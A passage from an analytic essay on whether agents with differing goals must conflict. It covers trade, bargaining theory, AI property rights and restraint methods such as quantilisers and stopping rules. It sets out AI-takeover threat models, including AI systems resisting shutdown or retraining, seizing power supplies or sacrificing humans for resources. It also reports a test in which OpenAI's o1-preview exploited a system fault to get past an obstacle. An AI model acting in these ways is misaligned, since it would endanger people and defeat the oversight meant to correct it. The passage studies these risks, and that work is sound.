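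Suppose each group has 50 planets and 50 stars. A planet is worth 9 to the paperclip-makers and 1 to the simulators, while a star is worth 1 to the paperclip-makers and 9 to the simulators. Each group then values its holdings at 500. If the simulators trade all their planets for all the paperclip-makers' stars, each group values its holdings at 900, because it has exchanged 50 things it values at 1 for 50 things it values at 9.

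If a second group of paperclip-makers, who care only about clips of their own design, replaces the simulators, both groups value a planet at 9 and a star at 1. No swap can then help one group without hurting the other, so both stay at 500 even though their goals are more alike. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* makes the same point with a religious example. Annie and Bob both care about worship but have different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, since no act of worship can serve both gods.

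Unrelated goals don't guarantee a gain from trade or compromise, though. The clip-maker and the bridge-maker both need only steel, so they have nothing to swap either. Tomasik notes that compromise offers no strict gain to risk-neutral parties whose goals completely exclude each other, because they value a certain share no more than a gamble with the same expected share.

A product that serves both goals can change this. In one of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maximiser is twice as powerful as a staple maximiser, so it would get 200 out of 300 tonnes of steel. Then someone designs a staple with room for paperclips inside. Suppose each tonne of steel spent on these staples also yields as many paperclips as half a tonne would. The staple maximiser wouldn't normally include the paperclips, but it can offer to do so in return for more steel. If it gets 150 tonnes instead of 100, the paperclip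 maximiser ends up with as many paperclips as 225 tonnes would have made, and both are better off.

Forethought calls such products *hybrid goods*. If two equally strong parties have linear values, a hybrid good can at most double the value each gets, because each starts with half the resources and can do no better than if it owned everything. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal for 100 value systems at once.

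### Deep ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik's main example concerns two groups whose goals look opposed rather than unrelated. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering of the animals in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. The groups are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner will decide the future. Each group values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so if they are equally strong, each has an expected value of 50.

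The two groups could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. They would keep some of every species and add robot animals and simulated wildlife that don't suffer. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each group would then be certain of getting about 60% of the value of complete victory, instead of 50% on average.

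The numbers are invented, but the gain requires only that each group can give up what matters least to it first, which makes the frontier bend outwards. Tomasik uses the curve

*D* = 100 − *W*²/100,

where *D* is the value to the deep ecologists and *W* the value to the welfarists. If the ecologists had an 80% chance of winning the race, the groups could expect 80 and 20 from fighting. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the deal for which the two sides' gains over fighting have the largest product. On this curve, it gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 33. Both do better than by fighting, but the welfarists get little more than half of what they would get as equals. As Tomasik acknowledges, compromises of this kind give more to whoever has more power.

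### Goods that everyone values a little

Much larger gains are possible when many people share a goal that none of them puts first. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example in which a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values. Suppose each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000 and a galaxy of happy civilisations, whoever owns it, at 1. Acting alone, everyone chooses the simulations and gets 1,000. If they all agree to create happy civilisations, each gets a million, which is a thousand times as much.

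The agreement is hard to enforce. If the other 999,999 people comply, someone who breaks it gets 999,999 from the others' galaxies and 1,000 from their own, 999 more than by complying. Governments now deal with this problem by taxing people to pay for public goods. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would allow voluntary contracts to replace taxes, but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. People might even alter themselves so that they no longer valued the shared good.

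People may also prefer a narrower agreement. Suppose a billion of the world's 10 billion people belong to one nation, and each of them values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as the same spending on a good that everyone values. They do ten times better by joining only with their compatriots than by joining with everyone. Forethought also thinks many people today spend a fixed share of their income on shared causes, whatever those causes achieve. An agreement that makes each contribution go further won't lead these people to contribute more.

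Deals of this kind also need a goal that the parties share. If a million people each value only their own simulations, they have no good to fund together. The clip-maker and the bridge-maker don't share a goal either.

### After the last trade

Trade benefits both parties only until they reach the frontier. Once the paperclip-makers have all the planets and the simulators have all the stars, the paperclip-makers would still like a star, but no exchange would benefit both groups. A defender of the six steps could say that trade only brings the parties sooner to the point where their goals conflict.

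But people can want more without trying to take it. Many people would like some of their neighbour's garden, yet they leave the fence where it is for decades, because moving it would be costly and the neighbour would object. The neighbours' goals are locally opposed that whole time.

Like growth, trade can give the parties more to lose. If the paperclip-makers could try to seize every planet and star, but would lose everything if they failed, the attempt would be worth up to a 50% risk of failure before the swap, but only up to 10% after it. The swap has used up the joint gains and left the groups locally opposed, yet they have less reason to fight than before. So step 6 of the argument doesn't follow from step 4, even though step 4 holds.

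### When the stronger party could take instead

A party that is confident of winning may still prefer to take what it wants. Fearon (1995) examines this choice in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asking why rational states ever fight when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses of war.

Suppose A and B dispute 100 units of resources. A fight would destroy 30 units and leave 70 for the winner. If A would win with probability 0.6, A can expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 from fighting, and B can expect 28. These are the payoffs at the disagreement point. Both parties prefer a peaceful split to a fight if A gets between 42 and 72 units, because B then gets between 28 and 58. Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*. It is 30 units wide, the amount the fight would destroy.

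In Fearon's own example, the costs are fixed sums. Two parties can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. The range of such splits is wider if the parties dislike risk.

The range moves in A's favour as A becomes stronger:

| A's chance of winning | A expects from fighting | B expects from fighting | Peaceful shares for A that both prefer |
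|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 35 | 35 to 65 |
| 60% | 42 | 28 | 42 to 72 |
| 90% | 63 | 7 | 63 to 93 |
| 99% | 69.3 | 0.7 | 69.3 to 99.3 |
| 100% | 70 | 0 | 70 to 100 |

Even when A is certain to win, a deal is better for A than a fight. But B would then accept almost any offer, and could get at most the 30 units that A would lose by fighting. If A could win for certain and destroy only one unit, B could get at most one. A party that can't make its opponent lose much by fighting therefore gains little from a peaceful deal.

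Differences in values can also let one party threaten another at little loss to itself. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat many animals, and she loses little if she carries out the threat. Whether or not Bob gives in, he is likely to see the world as worse than if Alice had never been there. Forethought warns that if bad outcomes matter more than good ones, threats that use only a small fraction of all resources could cancel most of the value of the future.

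### Why rational parties might still fight

Private information is one obstacle that can stop the parties from reaching a better deal. Suppose A and B each believe they have an 80% chance of winning. Each then expects 56 from fighting, and no split of 100 gives both of them that much. Once their estimates add up to more than about 143%, there is no deal that both prefer to fighting. They could correct the mistake by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

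The parties may also be unable to make binding promises. Suppose they will divide the 100 units for good next year, when A's chance of winning a fight will have risen from 60% to 90%. If they fight now, A can expect 42 units and B 28. Both would do better if A promised B 35 next year and kept 65. But next year B could expect only 7 from fighting, so A could break its promise and offer 8, and B would accept. If B foresees this, it fights now. Forethought thinks that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would remove this cause of conflict.

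Finally, some stakes are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this explanation for war less convincing than the other two, because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. If A and B drew lots and A had a 60% chance of winning, they would average 60 and 40 without destroying anything.

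Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who leave others to suffer the consequences of their wars, though both may matter a great deal in practice. Tomasik adds that when people regard something as sacred, offering them money can make them less willing to compromise. Even ordinary opponents miss obvious deals. In 2008 Toby Ord suggested that charities for and against gun control could each redirect part of their spending to a cause they both support. Tomasik knows of no organisation that arranges this, and suspects that each side overrates its own effectiveness or that the two sides' work doesn't exactly cancel out.

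### What people could offer an AI

An AI system has a reason to trade with people only while they have something it wants. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people could still have something to offer long after AI systems are better than them at every job. They rely on *comparative advantage*, the ability to do a job while giving up less than someone else would. Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in fees, so she hires Betty. The economist Noah Smith has argued that people could keep finding work alongside superhuman AI for the same reason.

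Whether an AI gains from trading with people depends on what it is short of. Suppose it needs someone to maintain its computers. A robot would use 5 kilowatt-hours of energy and two hours of chip time. A person would use no chip time but would need 20 kilowatt-hours for food, heating and other needs. The AI gains by hiring the person if chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, but not if energy is scarce, because the person uses four times as much energy as the robot for the same work. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

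The argument from comparative advantage also depends on people keeping what they own. It explains why Alice would rather hire Betty than do without her, but not why Alice wouldn't take Betty's house. If a person's work is worth 10 to an AI and the land they live on is worth 50, trade protects that person only if the AI would lose more than 40 in taking the land.

### Contract and property rights for AI systems

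Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to shut down or retrain systems whose goals differ from their own, and expect capable systems to resist. They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AI leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000.

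A right not to be deleted might not solve the problem, because it benefits the AI at people's expense, and people could later withdraw it. It may also be impossible to make the right generous enough. To stop the AI from attacking, people would have to leave it with more than 1,000 units. But they would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. They can do both if there are 5,000 units to divide, but not if there are 3,999.

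Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which people provide computing power in return for a vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

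That comparison leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the sides are extremely patient. If each trade counts 99.9% as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from attacking. For peace to be worth more than attacking, each trade has to count more than 99.94% as much as the one before. A small risk that trade will break down has the same effect as impatience.

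The model also ends when one side attacks, though a winner could presumably go on using what it had seized. If the AI could produce 3 units per round alone after winning, its total gains from trade would never match its gains from attacking. Trade has to give the AI more per round than it could produce alone with everyone's resources, and that again depends on how many resources it takes to support people.

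Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. The game has become a stag hunt, with a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one. Salib and Goldstein think law could still help by giving both sides a reason to expect peace.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict, so the opposite finding is not rare. These groups also had broadly similar abilities and needs, so the evidence applies less well to a partner that might one day do every job more cheaply.

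One worry is that AI systems would use their earnings to become strong enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that wherever these rights affect an AI's behaviour, they should on balance make it safer. Fines could also deter an AI that has property to lose. They would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They also limit their argument mainly to systems of roughly human ability, because an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people.

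But an AI that earns computing power may grow stronger with every contract, even if it has no right to improve itself. If people expect its chance of winning a conflict to rise from 60% to 99%, they are in B's position and have a reason to fight while they might still win.

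## How much restraint or concern for others would help

An AI that needs nothing from people might still leave them something, because it cares about them slightly or stops before taking everything. Under the argument's assumptions, neither happens, because each agent gives the other's goal no weight and keeps optimising until no gain is left.

### What a small weight is worth

Suppose A divides one unit of a resource between itself and B, and counts B's value at a tenth of its own. If both value the resource linearly, A loses ten times as much by its own objective as it gains from each bit it gives B, so it keeps everything, as it would at any weight below 1.

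With square-root value, A maximises

√(1 − *y*) + 0.1√*y*,

where *y* is B's share. At the best split, a little more of the resource would add the same amount to either term, so √*y* is a tenth of √(1 − *y*), and B gets about 1% of the resource. The first units are worth the most, so this 1% gives B about 10% of the value it would get from the whole unit. It costs A only 0.5% of its own maximum. With logarithmic value, B gets about 9% of the resource.

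| A's weight on B's value | B's share, linear | B's share, square root | B's value as a share of its maximum, square root | B's share, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 45% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |

A can leave something for B even if A's own returns don't diminish. If A values its own share linearly and B's value grows with the square root of its share, a weight of 0.1 on B's value still gives B 0.25% of the resource and 5% of its maximum value. A paperclip maker that values every extra clip equally could therefore leave a little steel for someone else.

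In Harris and Suo's grid experiments, the conflict over POWER disappeared at a correlation of 0.2 between the two agents' rewards. This correlation is different from a weight, because neither agent cared about the other's rewards.

### Would a powerful AI leave people a small share?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) argues against the expectation that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. To spare Earth, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap, giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it.

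Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people to survive, it would need to leave them only a small share of the solar system's energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for all 8 billion people. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

In the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares makes a similar argument about an AI completely indifferent to people. Such an AI can use both the Sun and the living things on Earth for energy, as long as the living things contain more energy than it takes to extract. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which gives the first a reason to get rid of them. A commenter replied that guarding people would take little energy compared with keeping them alive.

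These arguments show that abundance alone doesn't protect anyone, but an AI would need to give people's survival only an extremely small weight to spare them. Suppose an AI values the Sun's whole output at 1, with linear returns, and values people's survival at *w*. It leaves a gap for sunlight to reach Earth if *w* is greater than about 4.5 ten-billionths, which is the fraction of the Sun's output that Earth receives.

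Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made this his main point in a reply to Soares. He guessed that an AI would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by sparing people, mainly because keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. If the loss is that small, even a faint preference for or against people's survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more on protecting the environment or respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences could be just as messy. Even so, he estimated about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, and thought the most likely cause of extinction was conflict between AI systems.

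Soares answered that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling people, but would probably build its own improved version of them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of how such concern could go wrong. An AI might grant every human wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Or it might edit people to suit its taste, just as conservationists might, if they could, remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

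The calculation for A and B assumed that A's weight applied to what B values. Suppose instead that the clip-maker gives the bridge-maker's goal a weight of 0.1 but mistakenly thinks the bridge-maker wants model bridges. With square-root value, the clip-maker uses 1% of the steel for models, and the bridge-maker still has no bridge.

Neither side has much evidence about which concerns an AI would develop. People are the only example so far of a highly intelligent species with power over others, and their record supports both sides. Soares points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and that the remaining ones survive because some people enjoy having them around. Human concern saved some horses, but in the numbers and breeds that suited people.

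### Settling for good enough

An agent could also hold back without caring about anyone else. *Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting an option that meets a threshold instead of searching for the best one. A bridge-maker who is satisfied with five bridges can leave half the steel unused.

But this bridge-maker has no reason to leave the rest, because taking all 100 tonnes also meets the threshold. A satisficer might even build a maximiser to do its work. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that this makes satisficing unstable, just as the laziest option for a lazy person might be to create tireless servants, if they could.

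One party's restraint also helps others only if its best options are worse for them than its merely good ones. When A chose among 1,000 options whose scores for A and B were unrelated, A averaged 0.999 and B averaged 0.5. If A instead picks at random from its 100 best options, A's average falls to 0.95 and B's stays at 0.5. If A and B share a fixed budget, however, B can use whatever A leaves.

Researchers have tried satisficing on language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduced a way to maximise one reward while a model is answering and keep the other rewards above set thresholds. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) applied the idea to safety. The proportion of safe responses rose sharply as the safety score approached the threshold, then levelled off at about 90%. Raising the score further would have added little safety,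 and the paper warns that it could have made the model too cautious to reason well.

Both methods still maximise a main objective and only require the others to be good enough. They suggest that a second goal can be mostly met without being the priority, much as B got 10% of its maximum from 1% of the resource. Neither method was used to test whether a model does less harm when it holds back on its main goal, and *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing prevents a model from overoptimising its reward.

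### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more precise form of restraint called a *quantiliser*. It starts from a distribution of actions, such as the ones a person would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction, for example the top 10% (MIRI, *New paper: “Quantilizers”*, 2015).

A 10% quantiliser is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as a system that only imitates people. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times as great, even if its objective ignores that harm. For a 1% quantiliser, the limit is 100 times.

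Suppose human traders would be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans for making money on the stock market. Their profit scores run from 0.1 to 100 in steps of 0.1. The most profitable plan crashes the market and does 1,000 units of harm, which the score doesn't include.

| How the agent chooses | Average profit score | Chance of a crash | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the traders | 50.05 | 0.1% | 1 |
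| Picks from the top 10% | 95.05 | 1% | 10 |
| Picks from the top 1% | 99.55 | 10% | 100 |
| Takes the best plan | 100 | 100% | 1,000 |

The 10% quantiliser gives up about 5% of the greatest possible profit and avoids the crash 99 times out of 100. A quantiliser gives up more when the best options are far better than the rest. If people would find a cure for a disease once in a million attempts, a 10% quantiliser can find it at most once in 100,000.

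The protection also weakens over a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual steps in a row. People would take each step one time in 100, and each step ranks in the top 10%. A quantiliser that makes each decision separately takes each step one time in ten, so it is ten billion times as likely as people to complete the series. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games and that everything depends on the choice of distribution.

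Conflict at the frontier also depends on the distribution a quantiliser samples from. If people rarely seize control of resources or hand decisions to a maximiser, a quantiliser will rarely do so either. But ordinary clip-makers buy steel, and a quantiliser that copies the most successful of them will buy a lot of it, so it still competes for steel even though it is less likely to use strange or ruthless methods.

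Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilisers in three simple simulations with flawed objectives. One agent had to drive a car out of a valley but was rewarded for being far to the right, so the full optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. Another had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning, and fell over. The third played pinball and trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely.

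The quantilisers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations and did better than the full optimisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, where the best version copied the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations, but did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task in which the quantiliser had a theoretical guarantee of minimum performance. Carey proves that quantilising offers the best guarantee when the objective can overstate true performance by any amount but understate it only up to a limit. Otherwise, imitation or full optimisation has the better guarantee.

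Cross and colleagues favour limited optimisation and give quantilisers as an example, but Forethought considers it an open problem how to train one.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth discusses a strategy in which people let an AI maximise a proxy while they watch whether what they really value is rising or falling. When it starts to fall, they stop the AI, look for a better proxy and begin again. This strategy doesn't require a distribution of ordinary actions or an exact measure of what people value.

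In the recommendation system, stopping when the designers' value peaks gives a proxy score of 10 instead of 14.14, a loss of 29%. If the designers didn't notice that their value was falling until the proxy reached 14, that value would already be back at its starting level of 16.

The best time to stop also depends on whose value counts. Someone who cared only about diversity and well-being would want to stop earlier, at the frontier, so the designers' stopping rule doesn't protect people with other goals.

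Neth lists several other ways the strategy can fail. Value may fall from the start, or the harm may appear only after a delay. A natural disaster could reduce value while the optimisation was helping, and people might then stop the optimisation by mistake. Institutions may have legal reasons to carry on, and an AI may resist being switched off. Neth still thinks that making an AI accept a shutdown is probably easier than finding the ideal proxy for every situation.

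### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the objective at regular intervals. At each stage, the proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity (value per unit of resource), and the robot keeps the others constant. They prove that this process leads to the best feasible state if their compactness condition holds.

In the recommendation system, four stages are enough if each proxy is the sum of two attributes:

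| Attributes in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Designers' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.48 | 2 | 6 | 5.48 | 18.95 |
| Engagement and diversity | 5.48 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The robot never drives an attribute to zero, because each proxy includes whatever the robot is allowed to reduce.

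Neth objects that the method needs the same measurements that the designers lacked when they resorted to a proxy. The first stage already includes well-being, which the designers could hardly measure. To find each attribute's sensitivity, they must also know how much it contributes to true value. And the robot can't keep an attribute constant unless someone can tell when it changes.

A less demanding version would hold diversity and well-being at 6 and let the system raise the other two. The system would stop at the frontier with a value of 19.48, only 0.52 below the best, but the designers would still have to detect changes in well-being. Neth accepts that revising a proxy or checking several at once sometimes helps, but a harm that none of them measures can still go unnoticed.

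### What competition does to restraint

Restraint may not last if rivals gain by abandoning it. A recommendation company that stops at the designers' peak has revenue of 5, while a rival that keeps optimising can reach 7.07, or 41% more. In the trading example, most of the harm from a crash would fall on people other than the client, so the client might prefer the maximiser.

Yudkowsky expects AI companies to face the same pressure. He thinks a company whose AI was content with one solar panel in the woods would call the project a failure and build another AI. His evidence is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a second fault in the test system and used it to start a new copy of the program, with a command that revealed the answer. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems produces this kind of persistence.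 The episode shows a model working around an obstacle, but a persistent agent can still stop when its task is done.

How far restraint sets an AI back depends mostly on how much it slows growth. Suppose two AIs start equal and one grows 10% more slowly because it reinvests only 90% of its output. When its rival has grown a thousandfold, the slower AI has grown about 500-fold and owns a third of their combined resources. When the rival has grown a millionfold, the slower AI owns a fifth. If it had given up only the sunlight that reaches Earth, it would trail its rival by less than one part in 100 million.

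Delay can set an AI back much more than giving up a small share. If output doubled every month, an AI that waited a month to keep Earth habitable would be half the size of an otherwise equal rival that didn't wait. The delay Christiano described would make almost no difference to a lone AI in the long run, but it could decide the winner of a war between AIs. Rivals could avoid this if they all agreed to wait and each could check that the others were waiting.
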